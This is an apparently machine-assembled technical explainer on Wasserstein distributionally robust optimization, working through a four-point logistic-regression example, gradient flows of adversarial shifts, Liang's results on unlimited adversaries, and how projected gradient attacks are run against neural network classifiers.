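| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.674 | 0.470 | 0.439 | 0.172 | 0.744 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.407 | 0.356 | 0.054 | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| 1.5 | 1.122 | 0.264 | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.787 | 0.815 |

The forecast is too low in every row because the logistic loss of a linear classifier curves upwards, so a point moving towards the wrong side gains loss faster as it goes. For a redrawn-label adversary, the forecast can be too high. If the four-point classifier is perfect, its expected loss starts at 0.511, and the forecast for W_2 at the same budget is 0.592, but the step only raises the loss to 0.575 because the gradient shrinks as the points approach the boundary. That adversary's moves are also much more even, at 0.606, 0.423, 0.528 and 0.418.

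*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives the next term of the expansion. The correction keeps the first-order moves and adds half the average of the loss's curvature times the squared distance moved. In the example under W_2, it raises the forecast from 0.760 to 0.786, against a true value of 0.784. The theorem assumes a distribution without point masses and, in effect, a concave loss, so it doesn't formally cover four points with a logistic loss. The formula still works here because the budget is small enough for each point to have a single best position that varies smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier on the budget.

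How small the budget must be for the first-order forecast to be accurate depends on the model. Bai and colleagues use the forecast to derive a lower bound on the share of its accuracy that a model keeps under attack. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, a common test setting, some networks fell below this bound.

### The slope as a measure of robustness

G is the rate at which the worst-case loss begins to rise as the budget grows from zero, so it can serve as a robustness score. Computing it takes one gradient per data point. Bartl and colleagues propose it for neural networks because it does not depend on the architecture or the attack algorithm. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) calls such a rate the worst-case sensitivity and argues that analysts should treat it as a separate objective and weigh it against the ordinary expected loss.

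The sensitivity of the mean loss to a shift depends on the kind of shift. For an adversary who reweights points within a smooth f-divergence, Gotoh and colleagues find that the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss. If all points have the same loss, reweighting them can't change the mean. An adversary who moves points can still raise the loss in that case, as long as its gradient with respect to the inputs isn't zero.

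Like the gradients, G depends on the scale of the weights. Halving the weights of the running classifier changes no prediction, but it raises the mean loss from 0.543 to 0.561 and lowers G under W_2 from 0.435 to 0.218. By the linear forecast, the halved version has the lower worst-case loss at any budget above about 0.08. Comparing G across models can therefore mislead if one is simply more confident than another.

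### Solving the W_2 case exactly

Under W_∞, one step already gives the exact answer for a linear classifier. Every margin falls by ε|θ|, so the worst-case loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−margin + ε|θ|)). The four margins in the example become −1.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.5, and the mean loss is 0.745.

Under W_2 the step needs a correction, because the gradients change along the way. For a linear classifier with |θ| = 1, the condition at the peak becomes

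γt = σ(t − margin)

The unknown distance t appears on both sides of the equation, so one way to solve it is to guess a penalty weight, start with t = 0, and repeatedly substitute the latest t into the right side. This converges for any penalty weight above 0.25. If the resulting root-mean-square move is above 0.5, the weight was too low, and if it is below 0.5, the weight was too high. The search ends at a weight of about 1.053.

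| Starting margin | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end | One-step move | Exact move | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.860 | 0.839 | 0.817 | −1.817 |
| 0.6 | 0.354 | 0.459 | 0.407 | 0.436 | 0.164 |
| 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.395 | 0.356 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 2.953 |

The gradients of the two points near the boundary grow by almost 30% as they move, while that of the misclassified point grows by only 18% because it can never exceed 1. The exact solution therefore moves some budget from the misclassified point to those two, but this raises the mean loss only from 0.7838 to 0.7840. At this budget, the one-step formula achieves nearly all of the possible increase in loss, although its linear forecast of the mean loss, 0.760, is clearly too low.

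The misclassified point accounts for two-thirds of the total squared distance. For a neural network, the gradient's direction changes as well as its size when the points move, so attacks usually take many small steps and pull the points back whenever their movement exceeds the budget.

### Under W_1 the worst case is never reached

With p = 1 the payment is simply γ times the distance, and the small-budget theorem no longer applies. Extending its formula to p = 1 would give a slope equal to the largest gradient, 0.731, and a loss of about 0.908 at budget 0.5. The correct value is higher:

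worst-case loss = mean logistic loss + ε|θ|

which is 0.543 + 0.5, or about 1.043.

The slope of the logistic loss is always less than |θ|, so moving mass raises its loss by less than |θ| times the distance moved. Averaged over all the mass, the rise is less than ε|θ|.

The adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes by moving very little mass very far. Far onto the wrong side of the boundary, the slope is almost exactly |θ|, so nearly all the budget spent there buys loss at the full rate. Suppose all the moved mass comes from the point at margin −1:

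| Share of all probability moved | Distance | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the whole point) | 2 | 0.976 |
| 2.5% | 20 | 1.035 |
| 0.25% | 200 | 1.042 |

Each row uses the same budget of 0.5. The mean loss approaches 1.043 but never reaches it, because the slope of the loss is below 1 at every finite distance. The limit of these distributions doesn't reach it either. As the moved share shrinks to zero, they converge in the ordinary sense to the original data, whose mean loss is 0.543.

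The dual problem, which charges a penalty γ per unit of distance moved, gives the same answer. If γ is below |θ|, moving mass far enough raises the loss by more than the penalty, without limit, so the upper bound is infinite. If γ is at least |θ|, leaving every point in place is optimal, and the bound is the clean loss plus γε, which is smallest at γ = |θ|. At that value, however, staying in place is the only optimal move, and it uses none of the budget. Gao and Kleywegt generalize this into a test at the critical penalty, which equals the growth rate of the loss. If even the longest optimal moves at that penalty leave some of the budget unused, no worst-case distribution exists.

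Their simplest example has all the mass at zero and a loss of max(0, x − a). If a is positive, the loss is flat at first and then rises at rate 1. The adversary can always raise the expected loss further by moving less mass a greater distance, because less mass then has to cross the flat part, so no worst case exists. If a is zero or negative, the loss rises at rate 1 from the start, and moving everything by ε is optimal. The hinge loss from the previous section also rises from the start for a point whose margin is below 1. In the running example, moving the point at margin −1 by 2 would therefore be an exact worst case under W_1 for that loss.

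The limit is the same whichever of the four points the far-away mass comes from, even the one at margin 3. So the W_1 value doesn't indicate which points are vulnerable. It also depends on inputs that may be impossible, such as a patient aged 1,000. If the inputs have a bounded range, as pixel values do, the mass can't travel far enough to reach the limit. A worst-case distribution then exists, and its loss is below the formula's value.

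### The link to regularisation

Norm regularisation is a standard way to prevent overfitting that adds a multiple of the weights' length to the training loss. When inputs are unbounded and labels are fixed, the W_1 formula implies that training a linear classifier against this adversary is exactly norm-regularised logistic regression, with the budget as the strength of the penalty, so there is no need to compute the adversary's moves. Halving the weights, as above, raises the clean loss by 0.018 but cuts the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25, so the worst-case loss falls from 1.043 to 0.811.

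Le and colleagues credit Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015, 2019) with connecting this kind of robustness to regularisation for linear classifiers. Le and colleagues also cite Chu and colleagues (2026) for conditions under which the identity is exact. The applications include logistic and hinge losses.

The choice of distance determines the penalty. Straight-line distance gives a penalty equal to the Euclidean length of the weight vector θ, although the squared length is more commonly used. If distance means the largest absolute change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, known as the lasso penalty. If it means the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is the largest absolute weight.

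The other orders don't give a separate penalty of this kind for logistic loss. Under W_∞, the term ε|θ| appears inside the loss and lowers each margin. Under W_2, the first-order penalty is ε|θ| times the root-mean-square probability of the wrong label, so it depends on the data as well as the weights. Linear regression with squared loss has an exact identity under W_2, which Bartl and colleagues quote from earlier work. To get the worst-case loss, add ε times a norm of the weights to the root-mean-square error and square the sum. One choice of norm turns this into the square-root lasso.

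### When a point has to split

In the W_2 solution at budget 0.5, each point moves as a whole, but at larger budgets a point can split. Once the penalty multiplier drops below 0.25, the loss minus the transport penalty may have two peaks for a correctly classified point far from the boundary. One peak is near the point's starting place, where the penalty is small, and the other is far across the boundary, where the loss is high.

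For the point at margin 3, the two peaks are equally high when the penalty weight is exactly 1/6. One peak is at margin 2.58, a move of 0.42, and the other is at margin −2.58, a move of 5.58. The adversary chooses the near peak when the weight is slightly higher and the far peak when it is slightly lower, so the budget used by the best moves jumps from about 5.18 to 5.88 as the weight falls past 1/6.

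For a budget between those values, the exact worst case splits the point. At a budget of 5.5, about 44% of its mass goes to the far side and 56% stays near. The other three points each move about 6 units without splitting, so four points end up at five locations. Gradient ascent on the penalised loss, started at margin 3, would stop at margin 2.58 and not reach the other position.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for N equally weighted data points, there is one with at most N + 1 locations, in which at most one point splits its mass between two positions. At the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the budget, the adversary only has to decide what share of each point's mass goes to the farther of its two candidate positions. Because the loss and the budget used are both linear in these shares, and the budget is the only constraint linking them, there is always a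 solution in which at most one share lies strictly between zero and one. If the loss is concave in the inputs, no point needs to split.

Splitting therefore matters less as the sample grows, since one point among 50,000 carries 0.002% of the mass. For small samples, Gao and Kleywegt suggest replacing each of the N points with K copies that can move separately. If the loss grows at most linearly and the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the budget exceeds its growth rate, the increase in loss missed by moving each copy whole shrinks in proportion to 1/(NK). A program that can only move whole particles can then approximate a split, but the copies would need different starting positions or some random noise, because identical copies that follow the same gradient stay together.

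Splitting a point's mass among destinations matters more when the adversary tries to increase the number of errors instead of the loss. Le and colleagues design attacks for this case that first search for possible destinations and then set how much of each point's mass goes to each one.

### Distance moved and distance between distributions

A program that moves particles can easily record how far each one has gone, but the root-mean-square displacement is only an upper bound on the W_2 distance. W_2 uses the pairing of old and new positions with the smallest root-mean-square distance, which may not match each particle with its own starting point.

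The root-mean-square displacement can exceed the W_2 distance when points overtake each other. Suppose two equally weighted points have the same label and differ only in their margins, 0.6 and −0.2. The second point is misclassified, so the rectified margin loss has zero gradient there and the point stays where it is. If an attack moves the first point by 1, to −0.4, the root-mean-square displacement is about 0.71. But moving 0.6 to −0.2 and −0.2 to −0.4 produces the same final distribution with moves of 0.8 and 0.2, so the W_2 distance is only about 0.58.

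With logistic loss, fixed labels and a linear classifier, the recorded distances match the budget actually used. Points further onto the wrong side move faster, so those with the same label keep their order along θ. The two also match for any exact worst case with a positive penalty on movement. If another pairing of original and moved points required less movement, the adversary could use the leftover budget to raise the loss further. There is no such guarantee with neural networks and approximate attacks. An attack that caps the displacement always stays within its budget, but it may use less of the budget than the recorded distances suggest.

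## Where do the points end up if the ascent is never stopped?

Without a budget limiting how far the points move, the adversary can follow the gradient indefinitely, and where the points go depends on whether their labels are fixed or redrawn. If the labels are fixed, every point eventually crosses to the wrong side of a linear classifier's boundary and keeps going. If the labels are redrawn and the classifier is perfect, the points gather at the boundary. If the classifier is imperfect, they can cross the true boundary and keep moving in a direction that depends on what the model has failed to learn.

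### From repeated steps to a flow

Under W_2, the penalty form moves each point to the place where the loss, minus γ/2 times the squared distance, is highest. Mathematicians call this a proximal step of size τ = 1/γ. An adversary that wants to go further can take another such step from the new position, and then another. If ρ_k is the distribution after k steps, then

ρ_{k+1} = the distribution ρ that maximises E_ρ[loss] − W_2(ρ, ρ_k)² / (2τ)

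This is the JKO scheme, named after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto. Xu and Zhu (2025) point out in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the penalised worst-case problem is exactly one step of the scheme.

In the penalty form, the pull back towards a point's original position grows with distance, so the ascent stops if the penalty is high enough. Xu and Zhu describe the inner loop of Sinha and colleagues' method as a discretised flow of this kind. If the adversary instead resets the starting point after every step, the penalty applies only to movement from the latest position, and nothing pulls the points back towards their original positions.

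As τ shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, the path approaches a smooth curve called a Wasserstein gradient flow. Each particle then obeys

dx/dt = gradient of the loss at x

The plain gradient step of the earlier sections approaches the same curve, but the two steps use different gradients:

plain step: x_{k+1} = x_k + τ × gradient at x_k

proximal step: x_{k+1} = x_k + τ × gradient at x_{k+1}

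*{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows* (Santambrogio, 2016) identifies plain and proximal steps with the explicit and implicit Euler schemes for solving differential equations. The plain step is easier to compute because the gradient at the current position is known, but it is less stable. A proximal step never lowers the loss, but a plain step can overshoot and lower it. For example, with a perfect classifier and redrawn labels, a plain step of size 10 moves a point from score 0.1 to about −0.15. This is further from the boundary, so the point's expected loss falls. A proximal step of the same size moves it to about 0.03.

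The two steps give the same result when the gradient is the same everywhere. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* gives the example of a cloud of points in the plane where each point's loss is its first coordinate. Every point shifts by τ along that coordinate, so the cloud moves without changing shape.

For the four-point example with fixed labels and a W_2 budget of 0.5, the differences are small:

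| Method | Step size or time | Move from −1 | Move from 0.6 | Move from 0.8 | Move from 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain step | 1.148 | 0.839 | 0.407 | 0.356 | 0.054 | 0.7838 |
| Flow, stopped at the budget | 1.039 | 0.832 | 0.418 | 0.363 | 0.050 | 0.7839 |
| One proximal step | 0.950 | 0.817 | 0.436 | 0.375 | 0.047 | 0.7840 |

The proximal step is the exact worst case from the previous section. The flow lies between the other two because it uses the gradients all along the path rather than only the one at the start or the end.

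### The continuity equation

The flow can also describe a whole distribution instead of a list of particles. If ρ is the density of probability at each place and v is the velocity there, then

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0, with v = the gradient of the loss

The product ρv is the flow of probability, and ∇· measures how much more of it leaves a small region than enters. Under the equation, the probability in a region falls at the rate of this net outflow. Particles carry probability from place to place, but none appear or disappear. Pure reweighting violates the equation because it removes probability in one place and adds it in another without carrying it across the space between.

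If labels are fixed, each label has its own density and velocity field, because a positive and a negative point at the same place move in opposite directions. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) gives the equation for this version, but with a sign that would make the loss fall instead of rise. If labels are redrawn, one density of inputs is enough.

Each point's velocity doesn't depend on where the other points are, so the points move independently. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018), an early attack based on this flow, makes them interact by adding a term that rewards differences between the shifted distribution and the original. The labels stay fixed, and each point's velocity includes an average over all the other points, with more weight on those nearby.

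Zheng and colleagues also state that following the flow as far as the budget allows solves the budgeted problem. Without their extra term, this is only approximately true. At a budget of 1.31, the flow gives the four points a mean loss of 1.260, while the exact worst case gives 1.265. At a budget of 5.5, the exact worst case moves 44% of the mass at margin 3 across the boundary. The flow doesn't split that point and leaves it on the correct side, at a margin of about 2.5, because it follows only the local slope.

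Measuring movement differently changes the points' speeds. Santambrogio notes that, for a single point, a penalty on distance^p gives a speed of (gradient size)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The same exponent determines how a small budget is split among points. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0, so all points with a non-zero gradient move at the same speed.

Weigand and colleagues study this limit, in which a point raises its loss as fast as possible without exceeding speed 1. They prove that when distance is the largest change in any one feature, the iterated fast gradient sign method approaches such a path as its steps shrink, at least along some sequence of step sizes. They also extend the description from single inputs to distributions. In the four-point example, with straight-line distance, all margins would fall at a rate of 1, and the three correctly classified points would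 cross the boundary at times 0.6, 0.8 and 3.

### Fixed labels: every point runs away

Under the W_2 flow, the points have different speeds. For a linear classifier with θ of length 1, a point with margin m moves at a speed equal to the probability of the wrong label:

dm/dt = −1 / (1 + exp(m))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) gives

(1 + exp(m)) dm/dt = −1

The left side is the rate of change of m + exp(m). That quantity therefore falls by exactly 1 per unit of time, so a point that starts at margin m₀ satisfies

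m + exp(m) = m₀ + exp(m₀) − t

At the boundary, m is 0 and the left side is 1, so a correctly classified point crosses at time m₀ + exp(m₀) − 1. This is 1.42 for the point that starts at margin 0.6, 2.03 for the one at 0.8 and 22.1 for the one at 3.

| Time | From −1 | From 0.6 | From 0.8 | From 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.95 | 0.77 |
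| 5 | −5.64 | −2.65 | −2.10 | 2.73 | 2.66 |
| 25 | −25.63 | −22.58 | −21.97 | −2.04 | 18.09 |

Once a point is well past the boundary, exp(m) is negligible and its margin falls at a rate of almost exactly 1. The order of the points never changes, but the gaps between them widen. The first and last points start 4 apart and end up about 23.7 apart, because the last point spends a long time where its gradient is small.

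The crossing time grows exponentially with the starting margin, so a point at margin 10 would take about 22,000 units of time to cross. Making the weights ten times as large also delays the crossings here, because it multiplies the margins by 10, and the hundredfold increase in speed at a given margin is too small to make up for that. The point nearest the boundary crosses at time 4.1 instead of 1.4, and the furthest one at about 107 billion instead of 22.

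The points never stop moving, because the logistic loss has no maximum. The mean loss eventually rises by almost 1 per unit of time, and the error rate is 100% from time 22.1 onwards. Any linear classifier with non-zero weights would eventually reach 100% error, even a perfect one. The final error rate is therefore uninformative about the classifier, although the order in which the points cross the decision boundary is informative.

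### Redrawn labels and a perfect model

If the model's probabilities are correct everywhere and the adversary redraws the labels, the score s follows

ds/dt = −σ′(s) s

Every point therefore approaches the boundary without moving parallel to it. Close to the boundary, σ′(s) is about 1/4, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of e every 4 units of time but never reaches zero.

The four points of the example, now with scores of −1, 0.6, 0.8 and 3, come within 0.1 of the boundary at times 9.7, 7.3, 8.6 and 20.2. The mean expected loss rises from 0.511 towards log 2, or 0.693. In the limit, both labels are equally likely at every point, so no classifier could predict them better than chance.

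### Redrawn labels and an imperfect model

Liang works out what happens when the model has learned only part of the truth. The true weights are θ*, and the difference θ* − θ is what remains to be learned. Two numbers describe a point x:

a = θ·x, the model's score

b = (θ* − θ)·x, the part of the true score that the model misses

The true score is their sum, a + b. Let r be the squared length of θ* − θ divided by the squared length of θ, and let η be the step size multiplied by the squared length of θ. A plain gradient step on the expected loss then gives

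a_{t+1} = a_t − η σ′(a_t + b_t) a_t + η [σ(a_t) − σ(a_t + b_t)]

b_{t+1} = b_t − η r σ′(a_t + b_t) a_t

The terms with σ′ are the label part of the gradient, and the term in square brackets is the mistake part.

These formulas assume that θ is orthogonal to θ* − θ. Liang justifies this by pointing out that the original data may cover only some directions. The best model for such data matches θ* in those directions, and the shortest such model has zero weight in all the others. Then θ* − θ is orthogonal to θ, and b is zero for every original point. A model fitted to a finite sample meets this condition only approximately.

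Liang also requires small steps, with η below 1/(2(2 + r)), and an initial condition that the point must satisfy after some finite number of steps. By then a must exceed a constant greater than 1 (for points with a negative score, the signs reverse), a + b must be negative, and

a exp(a + b) / (1 − exp(2(a + b))) < 1

a exp(a + b) / (1 + exp(a + b)) ≥ (1 + 1/a) / (1 + r + 1/a)

The model must confidently predict one label where the other is actually more likely, and the point must be moving in a way that increases this mismatch. Liang calls this condition mild but assumes without proof that points come to satisfy it.

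Under these assumptions, the direction of x converges to the line in the plane of θ and θ* that is orthogonal to θ*. After T steps, the cosine of the angle between x and this line differs from 1 by at most a constant times log²(T)/T².

The proof follows the ratio of the two forces on a:

L = σ′(a + b) a / [σ(a) − σ(a + b)]

When L is below 1, the mistake term is larger and a rises. When L is above 1/(1 + r), the true score a + b falls. Liang shows that once L has dropped below 1, it settles towards 1/(1 + r) without ever crossing it, so a keeps rising and a + b keeps falling. L is hard to follow from step to step, so he bounds it using two simpler expressions, the left-hand sides of the two inequalities above. It follows that a grows in proportion to T, while a + b goes to minus infinity no faster than log(T). The true score becomes negligible next to the length of x, so the direction of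 x becomes orthogonal to θ*.

The orthogonality condition holds for the lender whose model ignores debt, with θ = (1, 0) and θ* = (1, −1). Here r is 1, and applicants on the limiting line have income and debt that are equally far above average or equally far below it.

### Squared loss: the points reveal what is missing

In regression with squared loss and constant noise, the expected loss at x is ((θ* − θ)·x)² + 1. A gradient step of size γ multiplies the component of x along θ* − θ by

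1 + 2γ |θ* − θ|²

and leaves every other component unchanged. This is the power iteration that numerical analysts use to find a matrix's leading eigenvector. The component along the missing signal grows exponentially, so the points line up with it exponentially fast. They end up where the model is most wrong and where a new measurement would be most informative. Liang calls this a blessing and the result for classification a curse.

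The regression theorem applies only to points that start with a non-zero component along θ* − θ. Points that lie exactly in the directions the model has fully learned have no such component, so they stay where they are. In classification, the same points do move.

Liang illustrates both results in a 200-dimensional simulation. The original inputs lie in a random 100-dimensional subspace, the true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/200, and the model is the best one for that subspace. In regression, all the points have lined up with the missing signal after 40 steps. Inputs in that subspace should have no component along the signal, so this run relies on some trace of it in the starting points, if only from rounding error. In classification, a two-dimensional projection suggests alignment at step 50, but the points don't line up in the full space until about step 175.

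### The next learner

Liang then asks whether the moved points would help a learner improve the model. The adversary moves the points for T steps and rescales each one to length 1. The learner draws new labels at the rescaled positions and updates θ by gradient descent. The theorems are proved in the limit where T goes to infinity first and the number of points goes to infinity afterwards.

In regression, a single step with a learning rate of 1/2 takes the learner to θ*. The points lie along θ* − θ, so the step corrects exactly the learner's error, and the noise averages out. This rate works because the points are scaled to length 1. At their actual distances, which grow exponentially, the same step would far overshoot θ*.

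In classification, the part of the learner's error along θ* doesn't shrink at all at any fixed learning rate. Liang notes that the same holds for any fixed number of steps and concludes that the learner is "trapped with no improvement". He says this is because the labels at the shifted points are coin flips, unrelated to the inputs.

### Are the labels really coin flips?

The next two checks are not Liang's, though they use only his recursion, his lemma and his theorem.

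According to the lemma, a + b goes to minus infinity for points with a positive model score. The true probability of a positive label therefore goes to 0 at these points while the model's probability goes to 1, so the labels are nearly certain to be the opposite of what the model predicts. The labels approach 50/50 only if the points are rescaled, because rescaling divides the true score by the length of x, which grows much faster than the score does.

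The table shows how one of the lender's applicants, who starts with an income of 1 and average debt, moves under the continuous flow. The figures come from solving the flow numerically, except in the last two rows, which use its long-run approximation.

| Time | Income | Debt | Model's chance of repayment | True chance | True chance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
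| 3.7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 220 | 100 | 105 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 2,020 | 1,000 | 1,008 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

At first the applicant's income falls and debt rises, which makes repayment harder to predict. At time 3.7, after a total shift of about 0.74, the true chance of repayment is exactly one half. With a perfect model, the applicant would stay there. This model still predicts repayment with a probability of 0.66, so the mistake term keeps moving the applicant, eventually to points where default is almost certain but the model gives repayment a probability of almost 1.

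An unlimited adversary therefore finds cases where the model is confident but wrong, rather than cases that are unpredictable. This model's expected loss at an income of 100 is more than 99, while a model that predicted one half on a coin flip would have a loss of only 0.693.

### Is the learner really trapped?

The classification theorem freezes only the part of the weight vector along θ*. When θ is orthogonal to θ* − θ, the model splits into two orthogonal parts: θ*/(1 + r), which points in the right direction but is too short, and a remainder along the line on which the shifted points lie. For the lender,

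(1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5)

The rescaled points all lie along (1, 1), and about half of the labels at each end of the line are positive. Position along the line therefore does not predict the label, and gradient descent on these points shrinks the weight in that direction towards zero. With a learning rate of 1 and unlimited points, the model's weights are (0.88, −0.12) after one step and (0.53, −0.47) after ten, and they approach (0.5, −0.5).

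This limit has the same direction as θ* = (1, −1), so it gives debt as much weight as income and classifies every applicant as θ* would. Its error rate is therefore the lowest possible. However, every score is half the true one, which makes the predicted probabilities too close to 0.5. For instance, an applicant with a true repayment chance of 0.88 gets a prediction of 0.73.

In general the learner approaches θ*/(1 + r), and its distance from θ* falls from √(r/(1 + r)) to r/(1 + r) times the length of θ*. The learner therefore improves, although Liang is right that it never reaches θ*. For a classifier judged by its error rate, the supposed trap leads to the best possible decision boundary. The coin flips help the learner by showing it which direction to ignore.

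The proof depends on rescaling the points, although Liang writes that he does this for convenience and that it doesn't change the qualitative result. Without rescaling, the component of the points along θ* keeps growing slowly instead of vanishing, and the part of the model that is fixed in the theorem starts to move. With applicants at an income of 100 and a debt of 105, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes the lender's model from (1, 0) to about (0.005, −1.05).

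With enough labels and a small enough learning rate, training on these applicants brings the weights to about (0.50, −0.53), close to the result with rescaling. But only one in 200 of them repays, so a sample of 100 would probably contain nobody who did. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, so the weights keep drifting in the direction of (−1, −1), and the model would eventually treat a high income as a sign of default. How much the moved points help the next learner therefore depends on the number of labels, the learning rate and how far the points have moved.

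Liang's results cover only linear models and a single round of this game, in which the points shift until their directions settle and then the learner responds. He expects extending the results to neural networks will be technically difficult and may reveal different behaviour.

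## How is the ascent run when the classifier is a neural network?

With a linear classifier and fixed labels, every particle moves along θ, so the adversary only chooses how far each one goes. With a neural network, the steepest direction changes as a particle moves, and no formula gives the particle's final position. The adversary therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradients after each one. This usually raises the loss a lot, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst shift within the budget.

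### The basic loop

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. With fixed labels, the procedure is:

1. Place a particle at each data point and store its label and starting position.
2. Run the network on every particle and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move each particle a short distance in the direction that the gradient indicates.
4. Enforce the budget. If a feature has left its possible range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel, set it to the nearest possible value.
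5. Record the mean loss and the root-mean-square distance from the starting positions.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the steps run out.
7. Keep the positions with the highest mean loss among those within the budget.

For redrawn labels, step 2 also needs a model of the true label probabilities and their gradients.

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network for every particle. Bai and colleagues ran 50 steps on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each attack took between 1 and 12 hours on one graphics processor.

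### Three ways to enforce the budget

An adversary can put a price on movement, project the particles back after each step, or limit the steps themselves.

With a price γ on squared distance, each particle follows

x_{k+1} = x_k + η × [gradient at x_k − γ(x_k − x_0)]

where x_0 is its starting position and η the step size. The second term is the pull back towards x_0. Each particle moves independently, so a program can process the data in batches of any size, but reaching a chosen budget takes several runs at different prices. The method also suits some distances better than others. Sinha and colleagues point out that if distance means the largest change in any pixel, a penalty on its square doesn't curve the objective in every direction, so they use a different algorithm for that case.

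Projection instead lets the particles step freely, then pulls them back if they exceed the budget. In a pointwise attack, the program corrects each particle separately. In a W_2 attack, it computes the root-mean-square displacement r of all the particles and, if r exceeds ε, multiplies every displacement by ε/r. This enforces the budget exactly, but the program must keep track of the whole data set because each particle's correction depends on how far the others have moved.

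Strictly, the correction should use the W_2 distance itself, which may be smaller than the root-mean-square displacement. Bai and colleagues describe this version, but they find that it takes too much computation to find the pairing of original and moved images with the smallest mean squared distance. Their experiments therefore pair each image with its own moved copy.

The simplest option is to limit the length of each step. If an attack takes K steps, each with a root-mean-square length of ε/K, the total displacement cannot exceed ε. However, a particle that curves or turns back takes all its steps without getting far from its starting point.

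The running example has a budget of 0.5 under W_2:

| Method | Move from −1 | Move from 0.6 | Move from 0.8 | Move from 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit: two steps of 0.25 | 0.836 | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.052 | 0.7838 |
| Projection: two more steps of 0.25, rescaled each time | 0.827 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.050 | 0.7839 |
| Price of 1.053, run until the particles stop | 0.817 | 0.436 | 0.375 | 0.047 | 0.7840 |

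If the projected ascent continues, it converges to the exact worst case in the last row. It stops changing only when every displacement is proportional to the gradient at the particle's new position, which is also the condition for the peak in the penalty form. The three methods hardly differ for this linear classifier. With a neural network they can end in different places, because the particles may follow different paths to different peaks.

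### The sign method and projected gradient descent

Bai and colleagues turn the formula for small budgets into a repeated step:

x_{k+1} = projection of [x_k + α × h(g) × (size of g / G)^(q−1)]

Here g is the gradient at the particle, G is the average gradient size from that formula, and α is the step size. The vector h(g) is the move of length 1 that raises the loss fastest, so it depends on which measure of distance between images the attack uses.

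Under W_∞, q is 1 and the last factor equals 1 for every particle with a non-zero gradient, so each of these particles moves by α. If distance means the largest change in any pixel, h(g) is the sign of each gradient entry, and one step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method. Several smaller steps, each followed by clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value, give projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard pointwise attack, which increases the loss here despite its name.

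With straight-line distance, h(g) is the gradient divided by its length. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.01), the sign method changes both features by the same amount, while the straight-line version changes the first 30 times as much as the second.

Weigand and colleagues interpret the iterated sign method as a discretised flow, which gives a rough check on the step size. If the steps are already close to a continuous path, halving their length and doubling their number should change the result little. Passing this check doesn't show that the method has found the highest loss within the budget, because even the continuous path may not lead there.

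### Why the search can miss the worst case

If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, a penalty weight above L on movement gives each particle's penalized loss a single peak. But many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so the curvature has no upper limit and no penalty weight is guaranteed to be large enough.

A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to show the problem. Suppose its score is

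f(x) = 1 − 0.2x − 3 max(0, −x − 0.2)

and a point with a positive label starts at x = 0. It may move by at most 0.5.

| Position | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.341 |
| −0.2 | 1.04 | 0.303 |
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.598 |

At the start, the loss rises to the right, so gradient ascent ends at 0.5 with a loss of 0.341. The loss is highest at −0.5, but a particle has to pass through lower losses to get there. More steps don't help, because the ascent has already reached the highest loss on its side.

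This network is small enough to check by hand. For ReLU networks in general, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard when each input feature may vary within its own interval. The proof builds on Katz and colleagues' encoding of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a certain type of logical formula, as a question about such a network. A fast method for finding the worst perturbation in every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The theorem shows only that the problem is hard for some networks, so a particular trained network may still be easy to attack.

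The loss an attack reaches is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the moved points form a distribution within the budget. A failed search makes this bound weak. The penalty form also gives an upper bound, but only if the program finds the highest peak for every point. In the three-unit example, ascent with a penalty weight of about 0.116 stops at 0.5 and gives 0.341 as the upper bound for a budget of 0.5. This bound is false, since the true worst case is at least 0.598.

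Smooth activations make the upper bound more reliable. Sinha and colleagues recommend sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs), which equal z for positive inputs and exp(z) − 1 for negative ones, so their slope has no jump. The loss then has a finite L, and the penalty weight on moving samples can exceed it. They suggest checking approximately whether it does by computing the second derivatives at each training point.

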